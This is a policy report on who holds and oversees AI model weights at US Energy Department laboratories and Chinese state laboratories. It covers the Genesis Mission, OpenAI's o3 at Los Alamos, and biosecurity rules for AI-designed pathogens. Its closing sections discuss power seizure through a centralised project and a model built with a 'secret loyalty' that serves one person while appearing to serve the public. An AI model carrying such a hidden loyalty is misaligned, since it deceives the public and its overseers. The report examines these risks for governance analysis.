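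Beijing has less power over a model once DeepSeek publishes it. Brazil found that DeepSeek's online service censors answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The company can enforce this censorship because it runs the computers. A foreign user with a copy of the weights can avoid the online filter and retrain the model to remove much of any remaining bias.

Officials would therefore have to act before release. The export controls they were reportedly considering in July 2026 might do this, since officials had also discussed restricting foreign access to unreleased models. Graylin suggests several reasons why company heads felt no such pressure: they may not have heard about the plan, officials may disagree about it, or the plan may be narrower than a general ban on open release. DeepSeek still intends to publish its weights. If it keeps doing so, a state investor with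 no votes will be able to download each new model like everyone else.

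## The US Department of Energy laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, which study particle physics, batteries, nuclear weapons and many other subjects. The federal government founded them, owns nearly everything in them and pays for most of their work. Private companies build the leading American AI models, as they do in China, but the department's laboratories have started to bring those models in. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico runs an OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer, so the laboratory has a copy of the model's secret weights.

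### Federal property, contractor staff

Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The government owns the site, buildings and equipment, while a university, non-profit body or company runs the laboratory under contract and employs the scientists. The department itself runs the other one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

The contractor at Los Alamos is Triad National Security, a partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research non-profit Battelle. When Triad took over in 2018, most of the staff kept their jobs and changed employer. The department can therefore replace a laboratory's management without losing its scientists or moving its computers.

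The department gives each laboratory its mission, authorises its work, approves the choice of director and keeps federal officials on site. It also grades the contractor every year. The Office of Science, which funds basic research, gives its laboratories letter grades on eight goals, including scientific results, leadership and security. The grades affect the contractor's fee and its chances of a contract extension. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and rates them with words such as "excellent" or "good".

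Grades are a slow way to control a custodian, and the harm from one stolen copy of a model could far exceed any fee the contractor might lose. Security rules matter more. Triad employs the people who handle a model at Los Alamos, but they use a federal machine under federal rules, and the department can fine a contractor that mishandles classified information.

### Budgets for 2026 and 2027

Congress appropriates money every year, mostly by programme, and the department divides it among the laboratories. For the 2026 fiscal year the Office of Science received about $8.4 billion and the NNSA about $25 billion. Both amounts also pay for work outside the laboratories, such as university research and weapons plants.

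Congress had not agreed on a 2027 budget when that fiscal year began in October 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law that expires on 11 December. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for AI in science, spread over three offices. The two figures cover different things, so they aren't directly comparable, but Congress clearly wants to spend much less than the White House.

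### What the executive order requires

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The energy secretary is responsible for the mission within the Department of Energy, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the work.

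The mission's main product is supposed to be a platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers and secure commercial clouds with scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Scientists would use the data to train foundation models (large models that others can adapt) for particular fields. AI agents would then propose hypotheses and help test them. An agent connected to a robotic laboratory might be able to make the molecule it designed, so the platform's operators need to control access to the equipment as well as the model.

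The order sets these deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it.

| Deadline | Task for the energy secretary |
|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Propose at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify available computers, storage and networks |
| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
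| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year (24 November), then yearly | Report to the president |

The order is strict about custody in principle but leaves the details to the secretary. He has to set uniform security standards and vetting procedures for outsiders who use the mission's data, models or computers. He also has to write standard agreements for sharing models, and policies on who owns and may license what the partners invent. So the order doesn't settle who would hold the weights of a model that a laboratory and a company trained together.

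The order is also less durable than a law, since it depends on money from Congress and a later president can revoke it. Gil wants lawmakers to put the mission into law with support from both parties, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

### What the mission had delivered by late 2026

The department published a list of 26 challenges on 12 February 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). It has since unveiled the platform, which *The Genesis Mission Platform* (Department of Energy) describes as a single coordinated system of computers, experiments and data. The platform probably does not yet match that description, since Gil told Wilkinson in November that making existing datasets ready for AI would still take a huge effort.

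The research projects are easier to count. By June, Gil had received more than 5,000 proposals, which he called a record for the department. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects, or about one for every 17 proposals. ("Super intelligence" is the department's current term for AI in general and does not mean that a model surpasses humans.)

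The October announcement included 12 larger awards totaling $159 million and averaging about $13 million. Universities lead many of the projects. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for engineering crops and microbes, and the University of Washington will build tools for designing enzymes. Other projects involve fusion reactors, particle accelerators and radiation-resistant chips. Most of this is ordinary science, but university researchers will also be building models for designing enzymes and microbes, the kind that might one day need a custodian.

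There have been a few technical results too. In June the NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its engineers designed with AI and 3D printing and took to flight testing unusually quickly and cheaply. Scientists have also used AI to find two biomolecules that capture terbium, a rare earth element. These results are useful, but there are too few to show whether the mission will reach its goal of doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

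About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission. Since Congress hasn't passed a large separate budget for it, much of this is probably money the agencies already had for research. Some scientists worry about where the money comes from. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

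### Contributions from companies

Eleven companies have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Google and Anthropic, pledged the remaining $700 million. The pledges go to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February 2026 for joint work with companies, universities and others. It had about 70 members by November.

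These pledges are about five times the Senate's proposed ceiling for Genesis, but the comparison overstates the companies' contribution. A computing credit usually costs the company less than its list price, and scientists can't use it to pay salaries or repair a particle accelerator. Host (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that the companies contribute in the hope of later revenue.

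The department gets access to models it could not build, at little immediate cost. But scientists may arrange years of work around one company's model, which would make it hard for the department to refuse that company's terms later. The department could reduce this risk by requiring the platform to work with several models, including open-weight ones.

### Models the laboratories train themselves

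The laboratories mostly train specialised scientific models. At Los Alamos, a team led by Perez built models that predict the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces between them, from the atoms' positions alone. The Venado supercomputer ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day to produce the training examples. Los Alamos reports that the team could then make a new model within 24 hours, whereas the calculations alone would otherwise have taken weeks. Another group there has used AI with billions of parameters to predict when materials will fail (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has trained weather and climate models with up to 113 billion parameters.

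In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI in science, largely at its laboratories. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that $30 million of this went to Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, for a consortium that builds scientific models.

General-purpose models come from companies. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational science at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale the laboratory was "not in a leadership role". Computing power is part of the reason. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, each of which performs roughly 1 petaflop/s at half precision. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 113 days:

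10^25 ÷ (2,560 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 9.8 million seconds

Companies now train their best models with many times more operations, so Venado is far better suited to running a large model than to training one. The 10 exaflop/s often quoted for the machine must refer to less precise arithmetic.

The laboratories get company models in different ways. In May 2024 Sandia gave its staff a separate version of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified questions. It ran in Sandia's own section of Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Sandia Lab News (2025). Los Alamos went further and put a company model's weights on a government machine.

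| Model | Who owns the machine | Who has the weights | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic models at Los Alamos | US government | The laboratory | Laboratory scientists |
| Sandia's ChatGPT | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft, presumably | Sandia employees |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | US government | OpenAI, with a copy at Los Alamos | Scientists at three weapons laboratories |

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

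In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install an OpenAI reasoning model on the Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) names Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia as the users. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes how an OpenAI representative arrived in May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. Scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. By the end of August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had announced that o3 was running on a classified network, where scientists could use it for weapons research.

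The laboratory has a copy of the weights on site, and OpenAI still has the original. The model on Venado therefore has two custodians, and the government can't keep it secret from OpenAI or stop the company from selling access to it elsewhere. This hardly matters for o3, since OpenAI was already selling it to the public. With a dangerous model, the government would face the same problem of leftover copies as after a joint training run at Peng Cheng.

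Scientists at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much like a chatbot. For nuclear security work, OpenAI's agreement provides for "careful and selective review of use cases" and for AI safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances, which gives the company some influence over how the laboratories use the model. But Venado isn't connected to the internet, so OpenAI can't routinely monitor what people ask, as it can on its commercial service. It must rely on what the laboratories tell it and what its cleared staff are allowed to see.

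It is less clear whether the laboratory can inspect the model. Its administrators can probably copy or examine the files, unless OpenAI has protected them with encryption or special hardware. OpenAI and the laboratory didn't say in their announcements whether staff may study o3's weights, retrain it or measure what it can do without its safeguards. The laboratory has relevant experience from working with OpenAI on the safety and reasoning abilities of an earlier model (Los Alamos National Laboratory). OpenAI also describes joint work in physical laboratories to find out how much its models could help someone create a biological weapon.

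If Los Alamos trained a copy of o3 on results from nuclear tests, OpenAI might have no right to take back the new weights, because they could contain information about nuclear weapon design. American law treats such information as secret from the moment someone creates it. The laboratory has the data, since the United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before 1992. Vox reports that AI systems now learn from the records, but does not say whether o3 has been retrained.

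The two parties did not say in their announcements what happens when the agreement ends. OpenAI can cut off a normal customer by closing an account, but someone at Los Alamos would have to delete a model on a closed network. The company probably couldn't take back the storage drives either, because drives that have been on a classified system normally stay under government control or are shredded. So the contract would need to require deletion and let a cleared OpenAI employee witness it. If the government refused to delete the model, OpenAI would have to go to court over a secret system.

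The closed network also prevents automatic updates, so each replacement model needs another secure delivery. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it is well behind the frontier at the end of 2026. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported growing use of the models after a year of the partnership, so its scientists evidently still find them worth using.

The staff Vox interviewed were relaxed about AI's more extreme dangers. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said he had never had a conversation there about the probability of an AI catastrophe. People who work with plutonium know a lot about securing dangerous materials, but a custodian of a much more capable model would also need people who worry about what the model itself might do.

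### Computing time for outside scientists

Scientists outside the laboratories can win time on some of the department's largest computers through open competition. The best-known programme, INCITE, allocates up to about 60 per cent of the time on Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. Applicants can come from universities, companies or government bodies, in the United States or abroad, and don't need other funding from the department.

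An applicant explains the scientific question, requests computing time and shows that the software can use a large part of the machine efficiently. Outside scientists judge the project's merit, and computing specialists check whether it is technically ready. Winners pay nothing if they intend to publish their results, but a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost. A second programme gives time to projects that match the department's priorities, and the directors of the computing centres can allocate the rest, often to newcomers who need to test their software.

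Peer review makes it harder for officials to reserve the machines for favoured institutions. It is less useful for finding dangerous projects, because reviewers look mainly for good science and a search for toxic molecules can be excellent science. The centres also screen users and check whether export rules apply to a project, but they do this before the work starts. Someone would have to monitor what the project runs to notice a later change of purpose.

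The classified machines are closed to this competition. El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, which LineShine overtook, is mainly for nuclear weapons work. Venado's move to the classified network cut off some ongoing scientific projects. Los Alamos plans to make up for this with two new machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science. The NNSA (2026) says Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

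A government that restricts access to its best scientific model would face the same choice, because tighter control means fewer chemists and biologists can use it. The government might be able to run two versions, as Los Alamos plans to do with its computers, but only if the open version lacks the abilities that made the original dangerous.

### Congress, auditors, courts and the press

Congress has the strongest outside check on the laboratories because it controls their money. It has already used this power to limit the Genesis budget. Committees can also call officials to testify, as the House science committee did with Gil in December 2025. But the energy secretary sends Gil's annual progress report to the president, and the executive order doesn't require anyone to send it to Congress or publish it.

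The department's inspector general audits it internally and can examine contractors' records. The office is supposed to be independent, but the president can remove its head. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued. Inspectors general may be slower to write an unwelcome report if they expect to be fired for it.

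The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the president can't direct its audits. It has kept parts of the department's contract management on its list of high-risk federal programmes since 1990, which shows that its auditors are persistent but can't force the department to fix a problem. They recommend changes, and Congress has to press the department to make them.

In September 2026, Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a lawsuit by his publication, The Intercept, had revealed that the US military wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". The contract was with the Defense Department, but the same records law covers the Energy Department, so courts can order it to release documents too. The case is relevant to custody because a government customer may want fewer safeguards than the developer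 does, and the public might learn about it only if a journalist sues.

The records law has exceptions for classified information and companies' trade secrets, and a contract for a model on a weapons laboratory's network could involve both. The Genesis order also creates no rights that an outsider could enforce against the government, so a biologist who thought the department was vetting users badly could complain to Congress or a newspaper but couldn't sue under the order.

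Classification narrows these checks without removing them. Members of Congress have access to classified information because of their office, and congressional staff, inspectors and GAO auditors with security clearances can also examine secret programmes. But they lose help from outsiders. Any researcher can test a model that Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes, whereas only a small group of people could find out whether o3's safeguards still work on Venado. Many of the best AI safety researchers work at companies and universities and have no clearance. Journalists depend on invitations, and when Vox's reporter visited Los Alamos, he saw the computers but officials would not let him question the model.

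The department could widen this group by giving some independent AI specialists security clearances and letting them publish their conclusions without the classified details. It would still decide what they could publish, so readers would have to trust it not to suppress criticism.

### Department-funded work with Chinese defence institutions

The House Select Committee on China, which investigated DeepSeek, has also criticised the department's research security. Its report *Containment Breach* identifies about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged the department's funding or support and involved Chinese institutions. About half of these papers, roughly 2,200, had partners in what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base.

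The committee's investigators searched publication data for papers that acknowledged the department, matched these to more than 730 awards and contracts, and used Chinese-language sources to trace the partners' military ties. They also examined grant records and met department officials. The partners included the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Some papers relied on Chinese national supercomputing centres on the US Entity List.

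Like the count of joint papers in *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, this method shows relationships but not how much help anyone received. The committee counts any university that China's defence industry agency helps to run, so a paper by an astronomer at such a university could be on the list. Papers from large particle physics experiments, which can have thousands of authors, might also qualify unless the investigators left them out. The committee concedes that some of the grants began long before 2023.

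The money is also hard to trace because authors often acknowledge the contract for running an entire laboratory, which can be worth billions of dollars and also covers buildings, maintenance and staff. The committee complains that this hides what the department paid for. Adding up the contracts would overstate American support for this work, as with the grants that Stoff and colleagues counted.

Some individual cases are more worrying. The committee says a professor at Stanford University and the department's SLAC laboratory also held a position at a subsidiary of the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics. Another American professor, who had worked extensively on department-funded projects, had a 12-year partnership with a Chinese institution. According to Chinese documents, that partnership helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. Chinese officials may have exaggerated the benefit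 to impress their superiors, but an American agency should still have wanted to know about it.

The laboratories also employed or hosted nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals in 2025. According to the committee, several department executives defended this by arguing that the visitors would see how advanced the laboratories were and tell their colleagues at home. The committee called this "stunningly naïve", but it paraphrased the executives rather than quoting them, so they may have made a better case. For example, visiting scientists do useful work, and researchers on both sides publish most basic science anyway. The committee has a reasonable answer to the point about publication, which is that visitors can also learn practical skills and use equipment and software that no paper would provide.

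Few if any of these visitors could access the weights on Venado, because the classified network requires a security clearance and foreign nationals can't normally get one. The committee's findings matter more for the department's models outside that network. The department's research security office, founded in 2023, lacked full access to the department's own grant data and had too few analysts who read Chinese. Worse, the department did not check whether researchers followed their security conditions after receiving an award. If a Genesis team at a university trained a sensitive biology model, the award could include strict rules about the weights, and the department might never find out that someone had broken them.

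## Chinese and US laboratories compared as custodians

The table compares the four Chinese laboratories with the US Department of Energy's laboratories on the six custody questions. "Not public" means no published answer is known.

| Question | Peng Cheng | Zhejiang | Shanghai | Qiyuan | US Energy Department laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Shenzhen, Guangdong and probably Beijing; total not public | Mainly Zhejiang province; official total not public | Shanghai's government, plus some business income; amounts unclear | Probably the central government; amount not public | Mostly Congress, through the department; published |
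| Who commands? | A civilian director, under Party and government bodies | A civilian director, under the province and the Party | A civilian director, under the city and the Party | A PLA general in 2025; whose orders he took on laboratory matters is not public | The energy secretary, through contractors and federal officials |
| Who controls the computers? | The laboratory, with Huawei's support | Partners own the satellites; unclear for other machines | Unclear | The laboratory; speed not public | The department owns them and contractors run them |
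| Who decides on access and release? | The laboratory, or its contract with a company | The laboratory's managers; a committee advises on GeoGPT | The laboratory | Not public | The department and laboratory for their own models; an agreement with OpenAI for o3 |
| Who secures the weights? | The laboratory; arrangements not public | Nobody can, once they are published | Nobody can, once they are published | Not public | Contractor staff, under federal rules |
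| Who outside can inspect and correct? | No known body | A committee that can probably only advise | Anyone can test published models; no known body can demand changes | No known body | Congress, its auditors, an inspector general and the courts |

The American column has the fewest gaps, but that doesn't prove the American laboratories are better custodians. Qiyuan may guard its weights very well without discussing it. Because of the gaps, though, outsiders would have to take the quality of Chinese custody largely on trust.

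### Paymasters and commanders

One government pays for most of the work at the American laboratories, so only one has a strong claim on what they make. Three governments probably fund Peng Cheng. If its scientists trained a model that was very good at discovering new drugs, Shenzhen would probably want local companies to use it first, while Beijing might want its own experts to check it before anyone used it. Beijing would presumably get its way if it knew about the model.

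Federal money has a different weakness, since Congress often fails to pass a budget on time. Guards and system administrators would probably keep working through a funding gap, but a planned security upgrade might have to wait. A rich province can provide steadier funding as long as its finances stay strong.

The American laboratories also have written operating contracts that set out what the contractor must do. 李, 王 and 王 (2022), in a Chinese study of the department's laboratories, describe a three-way relationship between the agency, the laboratory and the contractor. A contractor that receives an improper order can object that the contract doesn't allow it and, if necessary, go to court. This gives the contractor only modest protection, because it also wants the department to extend its contract.

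A Party committee works through appointments and discipline. It could probably have a dangerous model switched off in an afternoon, without negotiating. It would be much less useful against an improper order from higher up, because the committee belongs to the same organisation as the official who gave the order.

### Military access, release and inspection

The best-documented military use of a leading company's model at any of these laboratories is at Los Alamos in the United States, which has announced that its copy of OpenAI's o3 is available for weapons research. No comparable evidence about a Chinese state laboratory is public, partly because China is less open about its laboratories. The United States says which of its laboratories design nuclear weapons, whereas outsiders have to infer Qiyuan's role from job advertisements.

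The American separation between weapons and science laboratories is weaker at the top, because the supervisors of both answer to the energy secretary. A secretary who wanted to move a biology model from Argonne to Los Alamos would probably only have to complete paperwork.

China's more open laboratories are easier to inspect than Los Alamos in one respect, but only because they gave up control of their model weights by releasing them openly.

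The United States has much stronger outside checks on its laboratories than China does, but the Genesis Mission adds little to them. The executive order in the Federal Register requires the secretary to report each year on the platform's status, its integration across the laboratories, its users, research results, partnerships and any further needs. The secretary may also report security breaches and dangerous capabilities, but the order doesn't require it.

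State laboratories in both countries depend on companies. Huawei supplies Peng Cheng's computers, and OpenAI supplied the model at Los Alamos. In biology, the US government may not hold a copy of the model it uses. In May 2026 OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that vetted developers and government partners could use its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to prepare for pandemics and biological attacks. Under a scheme like this, the company remains the model's custodian, with the government as one of its approved users.

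Both systems are also much harder to inspect when the work is for defence. But Congress and its auditors don't work for the president, whereas any Chinese official who can inspect a secret programme ultimately answers to the Party leadership that commands it.

### What Chinese planners studied in America

Chinese researchers have been studying the American laboratories for years, partly to advise their own government. The 2021 study by Ban Yanjun, Fang Chao and You Hanlin is one example. The Jamestown Foundation credits it partly to Qiyuan, but the journal's record lists only Tsinghua University's High Technology Laboratory and an evaluation centre at the PLA's Academy of Military Science as affiliations. The foundation may have found a Qiyuan affiliation in the full article, but until someone confirms this, Qiyuan's part in the study is uncertain.

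The study was part of a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project on how to build a modern system of national laboratories. Ban and colleagues compared three American pairs of universities and laboratories: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University and the Software Engineering Institute, and the University of California and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The first two laboratories work mainly for the Defense Department and the third for the Energy Department. For each pair, they traced how money, projects and people moved between the two institutions.

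They made four recommendations for China:

- match the resources of universities and laboratories precisely;
- connect the accounting systems underneath, so that institutions can settle costs with each other;
- use different kinds of partnership for different tasks;
- train successive generations of researchers who combine basic research with practical use.

The Chinese term for "practical use" can also refer to combat. The double meaning may be deliberate, given one author's employer, but the term is also common in civilian writing.

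Qiyuan's doctoral programme resembles the last recommendation. It can include placements with research institutes, industrial groups and companies, according to its notice for Harbin students. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since many countries train engineers this way. But for a laboratory guarding a model, each placement is another way knowledge of that model could get out.

Other Chinese authors focused more on how the laboratories are governed. 尹, 邢 and 王 (2019) recommended that China give its national laboratories legal-person status, which would let a laboratory own property and sign contracts in its own name. This matters for custody because a laboratory without that status might be unable to sue a company that kept a copy of its model. The three authors also wanted steadier support, better management structures and more strategic planning. Officials and researchers in Guangdong,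 the province that founded Peng Cheng, wrote a similar study for their own provincial laboratories.

These authors saw faults in the American system. 肖, 代 and 李 (2016) analysed a report that two American think tanks presented to the House of Representatives in 2013, which criticised the laboratories' badly designed structure and the government's bureaucratic management of them. Chinese planners evidently wanted the flexible staffing and long-term funding without the bureaucracy. The recommendations that Ban, 尹 and their co-authors summarise do not include outside inspection by a legislature or the courts, which would be the hardest part of the American system to copy in a one-party state.

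### A model that can design a pathogen

Suppose a state laboratory trains a model to design harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. During a test, a scientist finds that the model can also design a virus that spreads easily between people and escapes existing vaccines. Nobody has made the virus, and the only copy of the weights is on the laboratory's computer.

This is plausible, because scientists have recently shown that AI can help produce new viruses. Guerra (2026) points this out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* and argues for several layers of defence. In August 2026, Pappas reported in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that this research was moving faster than the rules for it.

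US laboratories may not have to report dangerous work to anyone. The most relevant rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced a 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens, according to the health department's preparedness office (ASPR, 2026). The new policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work on a biological agent that could, for example, make it more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, and that could seriously harm society. A lead scientist whose federally funded work might meet this definition must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

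The policy treats work on a computer differently, and doesn't prohibit building a model or using one to design new biological agents unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. The first gap is that the reporting rule covers research "with a biological agent", which probably doesn't include a design in a computer file. A responsible scientist would surely tell a manager about such a design, and the laboratory's security rules might require it, but the 24-hour rule would not clearly apply until somebody planned to make the virus.

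The gap could shrink by 16 January 2027, the deadline for agencies to issue their own guidance. The Energy Department could use its guidance to require its scientists to report dangerous designs. The White House science office is also supposed to convene officials from several agencies to monitor AI in biology, but the policy doesn't require laboratories to report anything to this group.

In China, the State Council's Order 818, in force since May 2026, covers new medical techniques that act on human cells or molecules. Before testing one on patients, researchers need evidence of safety and both scientific and ethics reviews, and must register the study with the national health authority. The authority can halt a study that proves too risky, according to Xinhua. The order would cover the gene therapy once it reached patients, but not the design for a pathogen.

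China also has a Biosecurity Law, rules on ethics reviews and rules for generative AI services. Any of these might create a duty to report, even though Order 818 doesn't mention one. The registry of AI services is unlikely to help because it covers models offered to the public.

**Who can stop release?** The energy secretary could almost certainly stop an American laboratory from releasing a model that the government owned. The Genesis order makes the secretary responsible for vetting users and enforcing secrecy and export rules. The July policy also tells research institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. Neither document mentions releasing weights, so nobody has an explicit duty to decide whether to release them, which is the second gap. If OpenAI had supplied the model, neither document would let the secretary stop the company from releasing its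 own copy.

The director of a Chinese laboratory could stop a release, and so could the Party and government bodies above the director. The director of Shanghai AI Laboratory could cite its risk framework, which calls for suspending the release of a model in the red zone, but the framework is voluntary. No known Chinese rule requires an independent body to approve the release of a scientific model. Beijing could probably act faster than Washington once it knew about the danger, but it would depend on the director for that information.

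**Who can order its use?** Under the US policy, the head of an agency can request an expedited review of work critical to national security after consulting the president's science and national security advisers. This review applies to research that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function, but the ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research still stands. The policy wouldn't require any review if officials only wanted the model to design more viruses on a computer, perhaps to prepare vaccines against them.

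Even less is known about China. The Central Science and Technology Commission can set a laboratory's tasks, and the Central Military Commission can give orders to a general who runs one. No known published rule limits what either commission could ask a frontier model to do. China and the United States have both joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing these weapons but allows defensive research. The convention has no inspectors, and a government could describe nearly any set of designs as defensive.

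**Who would find out?** If the American scientists asked for money to make the virus, a new independent body would review the proposal. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might harm national security. It may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists certified that their work was not dangerous. If the work stayed on a computer, the public would probably learn of it only through Congress, a leak or a scientific paper. In China, a leak or a scientific paper is about the only way the public would find out.

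All this assumes that the scientist tested the model before the laboratory published it, and Shanghai AI Laboratory did not report such a test for Intern-S1-Pro. If someone found the problem only after the release, the companies that make DNA to order would be one of the last barriers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who asked American lawmakers to require screening of these orders, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

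A private company that downloaded the model would also face fewer rules than a federally funded laboratory. In May 2025 the United States had no general biosafety law with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). One federal programme regulates dangerous germs and toxins, but only their possession, use and transfer. The July policy states that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. Extending the 24-hour rule to designs on a computer would be an easy improvement, but it would reach only institutions that take federal money.

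### Arguments for government custody

The security argument is the most persuasive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that preventing a determined foreign state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. The example of Los Alamos partly supports this, since few companies could match its closed network, cleared staff and decades of experience guarding nuclear secrets.

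But a company can get government help without handing over its model to the government. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, which researches the long-term effects of AI, notes that a government could provide strong security to several companies or require them to pay for it. A single government project would also attract more serious attacks. Being a state institution doesn't by itself make a laboratory secure. Peng Cheng shares its computers with companies, and the Energy Department did not check whether researchers outside its laboratories followed its security conditions.

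Supporters of a public project also argue that a government can use a model for unprofitable purposes. The Energy Department already does this with computing time, which it awards to outside scientists on merit. Some proposals would have several governments share control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, including the United States, over a purely American project, regulated companies or a project run by the United Nations. *AGI and World Government*, also from Forethought, proposes that such a project be temporary, give each member a fixed share of the votes and provide major benefits to non-member countries.

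GeoGPT is a small and discouraging test of international oversight. The geologists' union lost its say before the launch, and the committee that followed has no known veto. Fixed votes would help only if the members also controlled the weights, because a country that kept the model on its own computers could ignore a vote it lost. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* acknowledges other drawbacks, including more bureaucracy and more people who could leak the weights.

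The argument from scale is that only a government can gather enough money, chips and electricity. It is the main idea behind the best-known proposal, in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. Its 12 members unanimously approved the report, whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report also recommended giving the programme's suppliers the highest priority rating in the defence supply system, so that government orders for items such as chips would come before commercial ones.

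So far, neither government has used its laboratories on that scale. No Chinese state laboratory is known to have a frontier general-purpose model, and Los Alamos was using one that OpenAI had already sold to the public. This is a fair argument for a larger programme, but the commission wanted to spend the money through contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Unless those contracts required the companies to hand over the weights and delete their own copies, the government would have paid for a frontier model without becoming its custodian.

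### Arguments against government custody

One objection is that a government would turn a scientific model into a weapon. The presence of o3 at Los Alamos and the choice of a general to run Qiyuan give some grounds for this worry. A model that is good at finding new materials would be useful for armour and explosives as well as batteries.

Leaving the model with a company might not prevent military use. The US military asked OpenAI for a tool that would rarely refuse requests, and any army can download DeepSeek's weights. To reassure people, a government could give the model to a civilian laboratory and pass a law banning its transfer to the armed forces. An American court could enforce the ban if somebody discovered a transfer, but a Chinese laboratory would have to rely on the Party to restrain the Party's own army.

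Opponents of a national project also worry that it would speed up an arms race. A journalist wrote in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* that the commission's report rested on "threadbare evidence". Forethought's 2024 note gives reasons on both sides. With only one Western project, Western companies would no longer race one another. Pooling their computers could also give the United States a bigger lead, and with it more time to pause when the technology became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own resources and trying harder to steal the weights. A project whose stated purpose was to beat China would also be politically difficult to pause.

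That last point fits the Genesis Mission. The order that created it describes a race for "global technology dominance" and sets deadlines for progress, but no conditions for slowing down. China could plausibly copy an American project too, since its planners have studied American laboratories closely. But some Chinese scientists were already asking for a centralised effort in 2024, so China might centralise regardless of what the United States did. Its shortage of chips would limit how much it gained.

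The most serious objection is that whoever controlled the model might use it to seize power. Forethought's "very uncertain" best guess in 2024 was that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly for this reason. If one project had all the best models, fewer outside experts would be able to expose abuses. Someone could also more easily build in a secret loyalty, so that the model appeared to serve the public but served one person. The project would have no competitors forcing it to share its best systems, and it would work more closely with the president than several companies would.

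The existing checks on such a person are weak. In the United States, few people can test a model on a classified network, and the president can dismiss inspectors general. In China, the bodies that would supervise a civilian laboratory and those that would command a military one all answer to Xi Jinping, so another committee would offer little protection against him.

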